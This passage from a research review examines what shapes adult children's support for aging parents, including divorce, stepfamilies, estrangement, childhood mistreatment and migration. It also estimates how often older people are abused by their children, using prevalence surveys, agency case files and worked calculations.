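Suppose the daughter in the invented family helps partly out of altruism and partly for pay. She gives her mother's welfare a weight of 0.25, and her mother pays her $5 an hour. She starts at the same five hours a week and drops to three when her mother's savings disappear. The drop rules out pure altruism, and the remaining three hours rule out pure exchange, so two studies of the same family could reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. In *Inter-vivos transfers and exchange*, Norton describes the evidence on bequests as mixed, as one would expect if the motives are mixed too.

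Social norms also make these tests harder to interpret. A son who believes that a decent person looks after his mother will do it whether or not she has money, so in these tests he looks like a son who acts from affection. Another son may be repaying his mother for how she treated him as a child, or holding back because of it, which can't be inferred from her present wealth and health. Alessie and colleagues faced the same problem with equal inheritances, which could come from the pleasure of giving to each child or from a rule that parents feel bound to follow.

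Hunt estimated that the gap in care between daughters and sons would shrink by 81% if both had the same preferences about caring, and that wages explained far less of it. But a "preference" in such a model includes anything that makes daughters more willing to give care after accounting for wages and the other measured factors. It could reflect affection for a mother or a social norm learned from a lifetime of hearing that care is a daughter's job.

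## Studies of families over time: divorce, estrangement and migration

A one-time survey may show that divorced fathers get less help than other fathers, but not whether the divorce is the reason. In panel studies, researchers interview the same people every year or two, so they can compare how often a daughter saw her father before and after her parents separated. In a natural experiment, they compare families whose circumstances differ by chance, for example because only some won a visa lottery.

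Divorce, estrangement and migration can each take a child out of a parent's daily life. A divorced father may have lost touch with his son twenty years before needing his help, while a migrant may be devoted to parents who live 2,000 miles away. Studying all three helps separate the effect of the relationship on how much children help from the effect of distance.

### Divorced parents compared with widowed ones

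Children tend to do more for a parent who has no partner, so widowed parents are a fairer comparison for divorced parents than married parents are.

*Parental marital disruption and intergenerational transfers* (1999) compared divorced and widowed Americans and found that divorce reduced the help parents and children gave each other, particularly between fathers and children. According to a summary by the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (1999), a US government body, divorced fathers were much less likely to live with a child and received fewer hours of unpaid care. Remarried parents received less care from their children and bought more hours of paid care.

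*Consequences of Parental Divorce for Adult Children's Support of their Frail Parents* (2008) used three rounds of the Health and Retirement Study to examine mothers and fathers separately. Children of divorced parents were as likely as children of widowed parents to give their frail mothers care and money, but less likely to care for their frail fathers.

Pezzin, Pollak and Schone (2005), in *Marital Disruption, Step Children, and Transfers to the Elderly*, studied 4,863 adult children of 1,593 disabled Americans who were widowed, divorced or separated. Children of divorced parents were about half as likely to live with the parent as children of widowed parents. Among children with siblings, those with divorced parents were also less likely to help with daily living tasks. The analysis combined mothers and fathers, so fathers may account for much of the difference.

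According to a review by Glaser, Tomassini and Agree (2021), most studies have found no significant link between widowhood and how much contact parents have with their children. This suggests that parents lose help after divorce because of the separation and what follows it, rather than because they are alone.

The pattern may differ where norms of family duty are stronger. Zhou, Silverstein and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Divorce on Intergenerational Support for Older Adults in China*, found that divorced parents of either sex were more likely than others to receive practical help from their children. Divorced mothers were also more likely than married mothers to receive money, but divorced fathers were no more likely than married fathers to receive it. These results are hard to interpret because a parent without a spouse needs more help than a married one, but they do show that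 many Chinese children respond to that need after a divorce.

### Stepchildren

A parent who remarries can gain stepchildren but few additional helpers. In Pezzin and colleagues' sample, biological children were about four times as likely as stepchildren to give time and about four times as likely to give money. Among children with siblings, 7.3% of biological children lived with the disabled parent, compared with 1.6% of stepchildren.

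The gap was also large when the parent had only one child, who could not leave the work to a sibling. After adjusting for other differences between families, the researchers estimated that 76.8% of parents whose only child was a stepchild would live alone and 13.3% would live in a nursing home. For parents whose only child was biological, the figures were 65.7% and 10.3%.

Some biological children seem to make up for stepsiblings who do little. Biological children were more likely to give help if all the parent's other children were stepchildren than if some were biological. They were also more likely to live with the parent (an estimated 12.2% compared with 7.0%). According to earlier work by two of the researchers, this extra effort does not fully make up for the help that stepchildren don't give.

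A stepchild who does nothing for a stepfather may be busy looking after their own father, but the survey did not record that. It also did not record when the stepparent joined the family, so a woman whose stepfather raised her from the age of three counts the same as one who was forty when her mother remarried.

### Divorce itself or the years apart

After a divorce, many fathers see little of their children, so a weak tie in old age could come from the divorce itself or from the years apart. *Adult children's relationships with married parents, divorced parents, and stepparents* (2013) tried to separate the two using detailed life histories from 4,454 Dutch people. It compared each person's ties to different parents and stepparents, and counted the childhood years they had lived with each one.

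The differences between types of parent were large, but they shrank greatly once the analysis accounted for how many years parent and child had spent together. Much of the apparent effect of divorce therefore comes from having fewer years together. Even after the same number of years, however, children had weaker ties with divorced parents than with parents who had stayed married, especially with fathers.

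In *Family complexity into adulthood*, Kalmijn, de Leeuw and colleagues (2019) also studied Dutch families and found that a father's tie to his children depended on whether he was still their mother's partner. Stepfathers' ties were no weaker than those of biological fathers who had lived with the child for as long. Stepmothers had much weaker ties than biological mothers, even after accounting for time lived with the child. Comparisons within families suggested that these gaps did not arise merely because troubled families are more likely to divorce.

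If lost childhood contact fully explained why separated parents and their children support each other less, a divorce after the children had grown up should not reduce support. Manzoni and Vidal (2023), in *Parental separation and intergenerational support*, found that German fathers who had separated gave and received less support than fathers who had not, but the gap was smaller if the child was already an adult when they separated.

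Büyükkeçeci and Leopold (2024), in *Parent-child relationships following grey divorce*, studied late divorces using up to 13 years of interviews with 9,092 Germans aged 18 to 49, 606 of whom had parents who divorced during that time. The researchers compared the same people before and after the divorce and found that adult children grew closer to their mothers and more distant from their fathers. The amount of contact changed most and the amount of help least.

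American parents report much the same. *The Roles of Gray Divorce and Subsequent Repartnering for Parent-Adult Child Relationships* (2022) found that mothers' odds of frequent contact with their children doubled after a divorce past age 50, while fathers' contact fell. A new partner led to a further, lasting drop in fathers' contact but made no appreciable difference to mothers' contact.

The harm is also concentrated in families that were not close before the divorce. *Intergenerational relationships after parental divorce* (Buyukkececi, 2025) estimated the effect of a late divorce separately for families with weak, middling and strong ties. Where contact was already rare, it fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest drop compared with the ordinary differences between families. Where contact was above roughly the 60th percentile, it did not change significantly. Practical help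 likewise fell only in the lower half. Parents who had less contact with their children were also more likely to divorce, so a late divorce often weakens ties that were already weak.

Most of the parents in the German studies were probably too young to need care, which limits what the results can show about dependent parents. A son who sees less of his father when the father is 60 may still come to help when his father has a stroke at 80. Divorced parents seem less confident that their children will help. In *Expectations for future care provision in a population-based cohort of baby-boomers*, people who had divorced were less likely than those still in a first marriage to name a child as someone who would give them personal care.

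### How common estrangement is

Estrangement is a lasting loss of all or nearly all contact between parent and child. Estimates of how common it is vary with the relatives included, the period covered and the definition. A widely quoted figure comes from the sociologist Karl Pillemer's 2020 survey, which found that 27% of Americans were estranged from a relative, including siblings, cousins and in-laws (Reczek, 2026, *I talked to 68 adults who went no-contact with their families*). About 10% were estranged from a parent or child.

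Two panel surveys give separate figures for mothers and fathers. Reczek and colleagues used an American survey that followed parents and their children over several decades. The definition in the table's first row comes from *How Intergenerational Estrangement Matters for Maternal and Adult Children's Health* (Reczek, Thomeer and Bijou, 2024), which used the same survey. *Adult children's estrangement from parents in Germany* (Arranz Becker and Hank, 2022) used ten yearly rounds of a German survey with 10,228 participants. A 2025 YouGov poll asked American adults whether they were estranged from a parent.

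| Source | What counts as estrangement | Share of adult children estranged |
|---|---|---|
| American panel | No contact, or little contact and a poor relationship | 26% from a father and 6% from a mother at some point |
| German panel | No contact, or emotional distance, from a biological parent who lives elsewhere | 20% from a father and 9% from a mother at some point |
| YouGov poll | Whatever the respondent takes it to mean | 16% from a parent now |

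In the American panel, 81% of the children estranged from a mother later resumed the relationship, as did 69% of those estranged from a father. If none of these children became estranged again, about 1 child in 100 would still be estranged from a mother and 8 in 100 from a father. *Breaking off contact*, an article in the parenting magazine *Fritz+Fränzi*, reports a similar figure for fathers in the German panel, where 7% of participants had no contact with theirs in 2022.

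American children who became estranged from a father first did so at an average age of 23, and from a mother at 26. Most of those parents were middle-aged and unlikely to need help for decades. The high rate of reconciliation therefore mostly describes young adults and fairly healthy parents. It doesn't show how many estranged children come back because a parent has become frail.

In Korea's national panel on aging, the share of parents estranged from at least one child fell from 3.6% in 2006 to 1.7% in 2020, as participants grew older. Some children may have resumed contact when their parents' health failed. But estranged parents may also have died sooner than others, which would lower the share even if no families reconciled.

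Children have more say than parents over whether the relationship resumes. In the YouGov poll, 38% of people estranged from a parent said they had ended the relationship themselves, and 20% said the parent had. Among those estranged from a child, 70% would consider reconciling, compared with 35% of those estranged from a parent. Parents who want to reconcile when they can no longer manage alone may therefore find their children unwilling.

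A parent estranged from one child may still get help from another. N-IUSSP's *Silver splits and older adults' mental health in Europe* reports that nearly 10% of older Europeans had had no contact with at least one child in the past year, but many of them presumably had another child who did visit. However, *Gray divorce and parent-child disconnectedness*, a study of 930 Americans who divorced after 50, found that divorce did more harm to the mental health of parents who had no contact with at least one child.

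It is unclear whether more old people will be estranged from their children in future. According to Reczek, no study has tracked estrangement rates over time, so no data support the common claim that they are soaring. Losing contact with one child does matter more in smaller families, because a parent with two children loses half of their possible helpers, while a parent with five loses a fifth.

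### Children whom a parent mistreated

In the YouGov poll, 34% of people estranged from a parent gave physical, emotional or sexual abuse as a reason. Many of the 68 people Reczek interviewed had difficult childhoods, and some had suffered abuse. But they rarely described childhood as the immediate cause of the break. They spoke more often of how the parent treated them as adults, for example by refusing to apologize or insisting on obedience.

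Other mistreated children stay and end up providing care. In *Caring for My Abuser* (2015), Jooyoung Kong and Sara Moorman studied about 1,000 people who had cared for a parent. The participants came from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which has followed 1957 graduates of Wisconsin high schools and some of their siblings. About 19% of the carers said a parent had abused them in childhood, and about 9% said a parent had neglected them. Carers who looked after the parent who had mistreated them had more symptoms of depression than carers with no history of abuse or neglect.

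These figures show that abuse in childhood doesn't rule out care later. To measure how much it reduces the chance of care, researchers would also need to know how common abuse was among all children of that generation. If a fifth of them had been abused, abused children would be about as likely as others to become carers, but if a third had, they would be only about half as likely.

In *Childhood Abuse and Caregiving for Perpetrating Parents*, Goldberg, Kong and Moorman (2021) studied 969 people who cared for a mother and 280 who cared for a father. Carers whose mothers had abused them as children felt less close to their mothers, and this distance was linked to slightly more symptoms of depression.

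Good treatment in childhood also has effects decades later. Merril Silverstein and colleagues tested this in *Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course* (2002), using a study of Californian families that began in 1971. Children who had spent more time with their parents when young gave them more support later, as the models of reciprocity predict. But children also helped parents who had not made this early investment. Manzoni and Vidal, reviewing this and other research, note that adult children increased their support as their parents' needs grew, even where the relationship had once been strained.

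A parent who was cold or absent seems more likely to get little help, but many such parents are helped anyway. One reason may be that a sense of duty can outlast affection. In the German panel, children who believed more strongly in family obligations were less likely to become estranged.

### Why migrants' parents are hard to compare with others

Migration can separate parents and children who are on good terms. A son who leaves a village for a factory job can no longer carry water or drive his mother to the clinic, but he can send money. As a result, his parents may eat better but feel lonelier.

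*Children's migration and chronic illness among older parents 'left behind' in China* (Evandrou, Falkingham and colleagues, 2017) compared parents whose children had left with parents whose children had stayed, using a sample of 6,495 people aged 60 and over. Of those with a migrant son, 27% had a chronic stomach or other digestive disease, compared with 21% of those without a migrant son.

Such a gap could exist before anyone leaves. *Aging and separation from children*, a study of older people in rural China, found that migrants' parents rated their health worse than other parents did. They also had fewer assets, smoked and drank more, and were more likely to live inland, all of which could be linked to worse health. But they were better educated and more likely to have a living spouse, which could be linked to better health. Researchers can adjust for such differences if a survey records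 them, but it may not record, for example, that a family was already in debt from a father's operation when the son left to earn money.

A parent's illness can also affect whether children migrate. If children stay home when a parent is sick, the parents of migrants will be healthier, and migration will look good for parents even if it does nothing for them. If children leave to pay for a parent's treatment, migration will look harmful. Both probably happen, so a simple comparison of parents with and without migrant children could be wrong in either direction.

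### A visa lottery and other natural experiments

A lottery avoids this problem because chance determines who may leave. Each year, far more people from Tonga apply to move to New Zealand than it has places for, so it chooses them by ballot. Winners may bring a spouse and dependent children, but not their parents. The families of winners and losers should be alike on average before the draw, so later differences between them should come from migration.

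Some winners never go, so researchers must scale up the difference between the two groups:

effect of leaving = (average for winners' families − average for losers' families) ÷ (share of winners who left − share of losers who left)

In an invented example, parents of winners later have an average income of $1,900 a year and parents of losers $2,000, and 80% of winners and no losers have left. The difference of −$100 includes the fifth of winners' parents whose child stayed, so the estimated effect on parents whose child left is −$100 ÷ 0.8, or −$125. The method works only if winning affects the parents solely through the child's departure.

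John Gibson, David McKenzie and Steven Stillman used the Tongan lottery in *The Impacts of International Migration on Remaining Household Members* (2011). They found that the economic effects on the relatives who stayed behind were largely negative in the first years. The money migrants sent home did not make up for the earnings and work the household had lost. They also found that ordinary comparisons of families with and without migrants would have been misleading. But their results cover everyone who stayed in the household, not just aging parents.

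Few countries choose migrants by lottery. Elsewhere, researchers look for an instrument, something that makes a child more likely to leave but doesn't otherwise affect the parent. In *Alone but Better Off?* (2015), Marcus Böhme, Ruth Persian and Tobias Stöhr studied Moldova, where a large part of the workforce has gone abroad. Their instrument was based on differences in local migration networks and in economic conditions in the countries migrants went to. Parents whose children left had better physical health, apparently because the extra money improved their diet and let them rest more. The study found no clear effect on the parents' depression, memory or thinking.

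Francisca Antman's *Adult Child Migration and the Health of Elderly Parents Left Behind in Mexico* (2010) found a bleaker result. Parents with a child in the United States had worse physical and mental health. Antman's instruments included characteristics of the children, such as their sex and marital status. These affect who migrates but, unlike the Tongan lottery, they may also affect the parent directly. For example, a family with more daughters may provide more care whether or not anyone leaves.

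### The disagreement over China

China has the largest body of research on parents whose children have left, and the findings conflict. In *What Happens to the Health of Elderly Parents When Adult Child Migration Splits Households?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) used an instrumental variable and data from the China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study, a large national panel. They found that a child's migration worsened rural parents' self-rated health, lowered their weight for their height, and increased their difficulty with daily activities and their symptoms of depression.

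*The impact of adult children rural–urban migration on left-behind parents' health* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) used rural data from the same panel for 2013, 2015 and 2018. It found that migration improved parents' physical health, mainly by raising their income.

Each account is plausible for some families. A parent whose son sends home a good wage can buy meat and medicine, while a parent whose son earns little may have to take over his share of the farm work. An average for all rural parents depends on how many families of each kind are in the data and how well the method accounts for why families migrate. The evidence for a benefit to parents' mental health is weaker. Li and colleagues found that migration worsened parents' depression, Antman found that it worsened their mental health, and the Moldovan study found no clear change.

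In *Elderly Parent Health and the Migration Decisions of Adult Children* (2007), John Giles and Ren Mu found that adult children in rural China become less likely to work away from home when a parent falls ill. The effect was smaller for those with siblings who might provide care instead. Some children therefore live far from their parents partly because nobody needs them at home, or because a brother or sister has stayed.

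### Distance, opportunity and the earlier relationship

Distance also explains part of the effect of divorce. The gerontologist Adam Davey analyzed reports from 2,087 American parents about their 7,019 adult children and found that children of divorced parents helped less with everyday tasks. In Temple University's *Children of divorce less likely to care for elderly parents* (2007), Davey attributes this to what happens after a divorce, such as moving apart, rather than to the divorce itself. *The Long-Term Impact of Family Experiences in Adolescence on Mother–Child Relationships* similarly found that sons whose parents had separated lived farther from their mothers as adults, saw them less and gave them slightly less practical help.

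Where adult children live can depend partly on how well they get along with their parents. A daughter who gets along badly with her father has less reason to turn down a job in another city. If an analysis attributes differences in how children treat their parents entirely to distance, it will understate the effect of poor relationships.

A father's earlier relationship with his children seems to affect the help he gets more than a mother's does. Divorced mothers usually still get help from their children, but fathers often get it only if they stayed with the mother or lived with the children for long enough. Distance affects the kind of help children give more than whether they help at all. A son who has migrated can't wash his father, but he can pay a neighbor to do it. An estranged son may not help in either way, even if he lives nearby.

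## Surveys of older people: how many are mistreated, and by whom

Few carers will admit to harming a parent, so researchers estimate how often it happens by asking the parents. A typical survey asks people over 60 or 65 whether, in the past year, anyone has insulted them, hit them, taken their money or left them without care they needed. If they say yes, the interviewer asks who did it. Multiplying the percentage of people who report mistreatment by the proportion of abusers who are the victim's children gives a rough estimate of how many older people are mistreated by their children each year.

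### Two worldwide estimates

The most widely used estimate comes from *Elder abuse prevalence in community settings* (Yon, Mikton and colleagues, 2017), which combined 52 studies from 28 countries of people aged 60 and over living outside institutions. On average, 15.7% had suffered abuse in the past year. WHO's figure of one in six older people, about 141 million at the time, is based on this estimate.

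A newer review, *Elder abuse without borders* (Kitaw, Baylie and colleagues, 2025), put the figure at 27.6%. The table compares the two reviews, using the newer review's figures as reported in *Detecting Elder Abuse in an Italian Emergency Department* (Focardi, D'Onofrio and colleagues, 2026). The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is.

| Kind of abuse | Yon and colleagues | Kitaw and colleagues | Newer figure ÷ older figure |
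|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 15.7% (12.8–19.3) | 27.6% (23.5–31.6) | 1.8 |
| Psychological | 11.6% (8.1–16.3) | 20.9% | 1.8 |
| Financial | 6.8% (5.0–9.2) | 11.7% | 1.7 |
| Neglect | 4.2% (2.1–8.1) | 19.3% | 4.6 |
| Physical | 2.6% (1.6–4.4) | 7.9% | 3.0 |
| Sexual | 0.9% (0.6–1.4) | 1.5% | 1.7 |

The rates for the different kinds of mistreatment add up to more than the total partly because some people suffer several kinds at once. Nițulescu and colleagues misquote the older review's rate for physical abuse as 6.8%, which is its rate for financial abuse.

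### Why the newer estimate is so much higher

The two reviews' estimates probably differ because they averaged different mixes of studies. The older review includes only studies published by June 2015, but it is very unlikely that abuse nearly doubled in the following decade, or that neglect more than quadrupled. Prevalence in the studies Kitaw and colleagues collected ranged from 0.7% to 90.4%, so the average depends heavily on which studies a review includes.

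It also depends on how much each study counts. Reviews of this kind usually use a random-effects model, which treats each survey as a measurement of a different population. The weight of a survey is

weight = 1 ÷ (the survey's own sampling error + the true variation between surveys)

with both terms expressed as variances. When surveys differ as widely as these do, the second term is much larger than the first, and a small survey counts for nearly as much as a large one. Suppose that one survey of 7,000 people finds a prevalence of 15% and another of 300 people finds 50%. Among all 7,300 people taken together, the prevalence is about 16%. A random-effects average of the two surveys would be about 32%.

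Small surveys do tend to give high figures. Yon and colleagues found that prevalence varied with a survey's sample size, how it collected data and the country's income level. In *Prevalence and Risk of Abuse among Community-Dwelling Older People with Functional Dependence* (2026), a review of 38 studies of people who need help with daily tasks, average prevalence was 33.5% in samples of under 200 people and 19.6% in larger ones. It was 22.4% in random samples and 38.3% in non-random ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

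Recent single surveys vary just as much:

- In western Nepal, *Prevalence of family-based elder abuse and its associated factors in Gandaki Province* found that 56.4% of older people had suffered abuse within the family, mostly neglect.
- In southern Spain, *Prevalence and risk factors of abuse against older adult women*, a small survey, put past-year abuse at 49.3%.
- In seven provinces of Turkey, Bülbül Maraş and Ünlübaş (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Daily Activity Levels and Elder Abuse and Neglect*, found abuse among 22.8% of 448 people. Victims often named sons and male carers.
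- In São Paulo, *Correlates of Elder Abuse in São Paulo, Brazil* found 11.8% among 1,224 people in a population study from 2015.

Neglect makes up most of the Nepalese total, but the São Paulo survey did not ask about it, so some of the difference between the two places comes from the questions asked. A review that averages many local surveys like the Nepalese and Spanish ones will produce a much higher figure than one that relies mainly on large national samples.

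Combining surveys from different settings would distort an average further. Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings*, found that 64.2% of staff in care institutions admitted to abuse. This figure is a share of staff, not of residents, and does not measure abuse by sons and daughters.

For older people living at home in richer countries, 15.7% is still the better estimate of the current rate, despite its age. Australia's national survey found 14.8% in 2020, and a recent European synthesis cited by Focardi and colleagues found 15.4%. Neither average is reliable for poorer countries, where good surveys are scarce. The surveys that exist there often show more abuse, so the true figure may well be above 15.7%.

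### What the national surveys asked

The Australian survey is the best single source on who commits abuse. *National Elder Abuse Prevalence Study* (Qu, Kaspiew and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 7,000 people aged 65 and over living in the community. It asked about specific acts, and scored psychological abuse and neglect from the answers to several questions. Psychological abuse was the most common kind (11.7%), followed by neglect (2.9%), financial abuse (2.1%), physical abuse (1.8%) and sexual abuse (1.0%). Adult children made up about 18% of the perpetrators, more than any other group. Many of the rest were friends, neighbors or acquaintances.

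In the United States, Acierno and colleagues (2010) ran the National Elder Mistreatment Study, a telephone survey of 5,777 people aged 60 and over. In the past year, 4.6% had suffered emotional abuse, 1.6% physical abuse and 0.6% sexual abuse, and 5.2% reported current financial abuse by a relative. Another 5.1% had what the researchers called potential neglect, meaning that they needed help and had nobody to give it. This is broader than neglect by a responsible person because it includes people nobody had agreed to look after, such as a widow without children.

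The American survey counted children and grandchildren together. They committed about 19% of the emotional abuse and about 10% of the physical abuse. Spouses and partners committed more than half of the physical abuse. The survey was done by telephone, so these figures cover only people well enough to answer.

The National Social Life, Health, and Aging Project (NSHAP), which interviews older Americans in their homes, asked narrower questions. Its first round, in 2005 and 2006, covered 3,005 people aged 57 to 85. Laumann, Leitsch and Waite (2008) reported that in the past year 9% had been insulted or put down, 3.5% had had money or belongings taken or withheld, and 0.2% had been hit, kicked or slapped or had had things thrown at them. Children were responsible for about 15% of the verbal mistreatment and spouses or partners for about 26%. Most of the rest came from people outside the immediate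 family or from other relatives, such as siblings and former spouses.

The two American surveys differ eightfold on physical abuse, with 1.6% reporting it in the telephone survey and 0.2% in NSHAP. NSHAP's participants were younger on average, and few people of 57 are parents who depend on their children. Its interviewers also asked only one question about violence, while those in the telephone survey asked about several kinds, which gives people more chances to remember an incident.

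A high threshold can lower the figure as much as a narrow question can. A 2006 British survey of people aged 66 and over generally counted psychological abuse only if it had happened ten or more times in the year, so a mother whose son had screamed at her eight times would generally not have been counted as abused. The survey found that 2.6% had been mistreated by a relative, close friend or care worker, and 4.0% when neighbors and acquaintances were included.

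### Why children make up a larger share of reported cases

Adult children account for less than a fifth of abusers in most of these population samples. In case samples they account for nearly half.

| Sample | Kind of abuse | Share committed by adult children |
|---|---|---|
| NSHAP, people aged 57–85 | Verbal | 15% |
| Australian national survey, people aged 65 and over | All kinds | 18% |
| US telephone survey, people aged 60 and over | Emotional | 19% (with grandchildren) |
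| US telephone survey, people aged 60 and over | Physical | 10% (with grandchildren) |
| Emergency patients in Florence, aged 65 and over | All kinds | 45% |
| Confirmed reports to US agencies, people aged 60 and over | All kinds | 47% |

The Florence figure comes from Focardi and colleagues, who searched emergency records from 2017 to 2022 at Careggi University Hospital. They found 67 patients with suspected or confirmed abuse. Staff had identified all of them through the Rosa Code, a Tuscan procedure for suspected violence. The researchers found no further cases in diagnostic codes or forensic records.

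The records gave the abuser's relationship to the patient in 64 cases. The abuser was an adult child in 29 (45.3%), a spouse or partner in 23 (35.9%), another relative in eight and someone outside the family in four. With so few cases, the margin of error for the adult children's share is about 12 percentage points either way. Even the low end, about 33%, is well above the Australian share.

The last row comes from the National Elder Abuse Incidence Study (1998), which used 1996 data from a sample of American counties. Adult children were responsible for 47.3% of the abuse and neglect that adult protective services confirmed. Their share was highest for financial abuse, at about 60%, compared with 54% for emotional abuse, 49% for physical abuse and 43% for neglect. The study is almost thirty years old, but its overall figure is close to the one from Florence.

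The children's share of abusers differs between case samples and population samples partly because studies differ in whom they count as an abuser. The Florence researchers left out assaults by strangers and included only relatives, carers, people living with the patient and others in a position of trust. The Australian survey counted many friends, neighbors and acquaintances. Including more such people lowers the children's share, even if the children behave the same way.

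The kind of harm also affects which cases are recorded. People go to hospitals with injuries, and in Florence 61.2% of the patients had suffered physical abuse, while only 9.0% had suffered financial abuse and 6.0% neglect. People report a parent's empty bank account or bedsores to an agency, but few would report a neighbor's insult. Case files therefore contain more of the serious, repeated harm that happens inside a home, where an adult child is more likely to be responsible.

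The victims differ too. American protective services mostly deal with adults who are too ill or disabled to protect themselves. Many are very old and widowed, so they have no husband or wife who could mistreat them. Age explains less in Florence, where the patients' average age was 75.5 and more than half were under 75.

These influences don't have to be very strong to produce the gap. Suppose that children commit 18% of all abuse, and that abuse by a child is four times as likely as other abuse to reach an agency. The children's share of the agency's cases would then be

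(0.18 × 4) ÷ (0.18 × 4 + 0.82) = 47%

That is almost exactly the American figure. The factor of four is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it directly, but it shows that both shares could be correct.

Detection in Florence was also very incomplete. Staff identified abuse in 0.8% of the records screened, while emergency departments that systematically question older patients have found it in 2.9% in Switzerland and 5.1% in Canada. Screening everyone in Florence would probably have added less obvious cases, which could have raised or lowered the children's share.

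### How many older people a child mistreats in a year

Prevalence from population samples should be multiplied by a perpetrator share from a population sample. For all kinds of abuse together, using the worldwide average and the Australian share:

15.7% × 0.18 = 2.8%

So roughly 3 in every 100 older people are mistreated by an adult child in a given year. The range is 2.3% to 3.5%, based only on the confidence interval for prevalence. Using Australia's own prevalence of 14.8%, the estimate is 2.7%.

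Using the children's share from American agency files instead would give 7.4%. But that share comes from cases that agencies confirmed, and the calculation would apply it to a much larger group of mostly milder cases that no agency hears about.

For physical abuse, the worldwide average and the same Australian share give:

2.6% × 0.18 = 0.5%

However, the Australian share covers all kinds of abuse, and children seem to commit a smaller share of physical abuse. The American telephone survey's figures give 1.6% × 0.10, or 0.16%, even with grandchildren included. So roughly between 1 in 200 and 1 in 600 older people are physically abused by one of their children in a year.

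These estimates rest on several assumptions, and most of the likely corrections push them upward.

The first calculation assumes that if 18% of abusers are the victims' children, then 18% of victims are mistreated by a child. The share of victims can be higher, because some victims have more than one abuser. Suppose that 100 victims have 130 abusers between them, of whom 18%, or about 23, are the victims' children. If two of the parents were each mistreated by two of their children, and the others by one, those 23 children mistreated 21 parents. The share of victims mistreated by a child is then 21%, and the yearly rate rises from 2.8% to 3.3%.

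Older people without children also lower the average, because they have no child who could mistreat them. If nine in ten older people have a living child, a rate of 3.3% among all older people becomes 3.7% among parents. Since each parent has two or three children and usually only one of them is responsible for the mistreatment, this would mean that between 1% and 2% of adult children mistreat a parent in a given year.

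The weakest step is applying the Australian share to the whole world. Where most older parents live with a married son, relatives probably commit more of the abuse and neighbors less. If children committed 40% of the abuse in such a country and prevalence were average, 6.3% of older people would be mistreated by a son or daughter each year. Abuse by daughters-in-law would add to this, since they aren't counted as children in any of these figures.

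The estimate also relies on unverified answers. Some victims will not tell an interviewer what a son has done, and surveys seldom reach people with advanced dementia. For both reasons, the true rate is likely to be higher than the estimate.

However, these rates can make severe mistreatment seem more common than it is. Most of what the surveys count is psychological abuse, which can range from a few bitter quarrels to months of threats, so a rate of 3% does not mean that 3% of older people live in fear of a child.

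### The rate among parents who need help

The 2026 review of people who need help with daily tasks is more relevant to dependent parents than averages across all older people are. It found that 26.2% of people who needed help with basic tasks such as washing or eating had suffered abuse in the past year (confidence interval 18.1% to 35.2%). The estimate for people who needed help with household tasks was almost the same, at 26.0%, but far less certain.

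These figures can't be compared fairly with the 15.7% for all older people, because the studies come from different countries. The reviewers therefore also pooled studies that compared dependent and independent people within the same survey and adjusted for other differences. The odds of abuse were 1.53 times as high for people who needed help with basic tasks as for independent people, and 1.87 times as high in studies that counted people as dependent if they needed help with either basic or household tasks. If 15% of independent people suffer abuse, these ratios imply about 21% and 25% among dependent people.

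The difference was largest for neglect, with odds about five times as high among dependent people. This is unsurprising, since someone who can cook and wash without help is hard to neglect. The estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 16.4.

Bülbül Maraş and Ünlübaş, however, found no significant relationship between dependence and abuse in Turkey, where family conflict, poor self-rated health and little schooling were associated with higher risk. All 38 studies in the review also questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether dependence came before the abuse. Abuse can itself make a parent dependent, through an injury or months of neglect. But a Canadian study that followed people over time found that those who had more difficulty with daily tasks at the start were more likely to report abuse later, which suggests that the link is at least partly due to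 dependence leading to abuse.

The review does not give the share of this abuse that children commit, and the Australian share may be too low for parents who have lost a spouse and rely on a son or daughter. The table therefore shows the yearly rate of mistreatment by a child calculated first with the Australian share and then with 40%, which is close to the share in the case samples.

| Dependent older people | Past-year abuse | Mistreated by a child, if children commit 18% | Mistreated by a child, if children commit 40% |
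|---|---|---|---|
| All countries in the review | 26.2% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| High-income countries | 13.0% | 2.3% | 5.2% |

The figure for high-income countries comes from few studies, and its confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 28.6%. The reviewers had low or very low certainty in the evidence for their prevalence estimates, but more confidence in the comparison between dependent and independent people. A reasonable estimate is that adult children mistreat between 1 in 40 and 1 in 10 dependent older people each year, with the lower end more likely in rich countries.

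## Checks on the surveys: what goes unreported

The estimate that children mistreat about 3 in every 100 older people each year depends on what parents tell interviewers. Some parents tell interviewers about abuse that no agency knows about, and researchers can measure this gap by comparing surveys with agency files. Other parents tell nobody, and researchers can only guess how many. The estimate can also be too high if surveys count events that few people would call abuse.

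### Abuse that no agency hears about

The best-known comparison of a survey with agency files is *Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging. The researchers counted abuse in New York State in two ways. In mid-2009 they telephoned 4,156 people aged 60 and over and asked about abuse by people they trusted. They also asked 419 agencies, including adult protective services, police, prosecutors and domestic violence shelters, how many abused older people they had served in 2008. After adjusting for people who had gone to more than one agency, they arrived at 11,432 victims, or 3.24 per 1,000 older people. The survey rate was 76.0 per 1,000, so the ratio is

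76.0 ÷ 3.24 = 23.5

| Kind of abuse | Survey, victims per 1,000 | Agencies, victims per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 18.3 | 0.32 | 57.2 |
| Financial | 42.1 | 0.96 | 43.9 |
| Physical (survey figure includes sexual) | 22.4 | 1.13 | 19.8 |
| Emotional | 16.4 | 1.37 | 12.0 |
| Any | 76.0 | 3.24 | 23.5 |

Adult children made up 84 of the 428 abusers in the survey, or 20%, close to their share in Australia. Their share was highest, at 30%, for neglect, the kind of abuse that agencies miss most often. The ratio for emotional abuse is low partly because the survey counted insults only if they had happened more than ten times in the year and the victim called them very serious.

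The overall ratio is probably too high, partly because the agency count is incomplete. Ninety-four agencies did not reply, and 16 of those that did had no computer system that could produce the figures. But the adult protective services files also included some harm by people who had no relationship of trust with the victim, which lowers the ratio.

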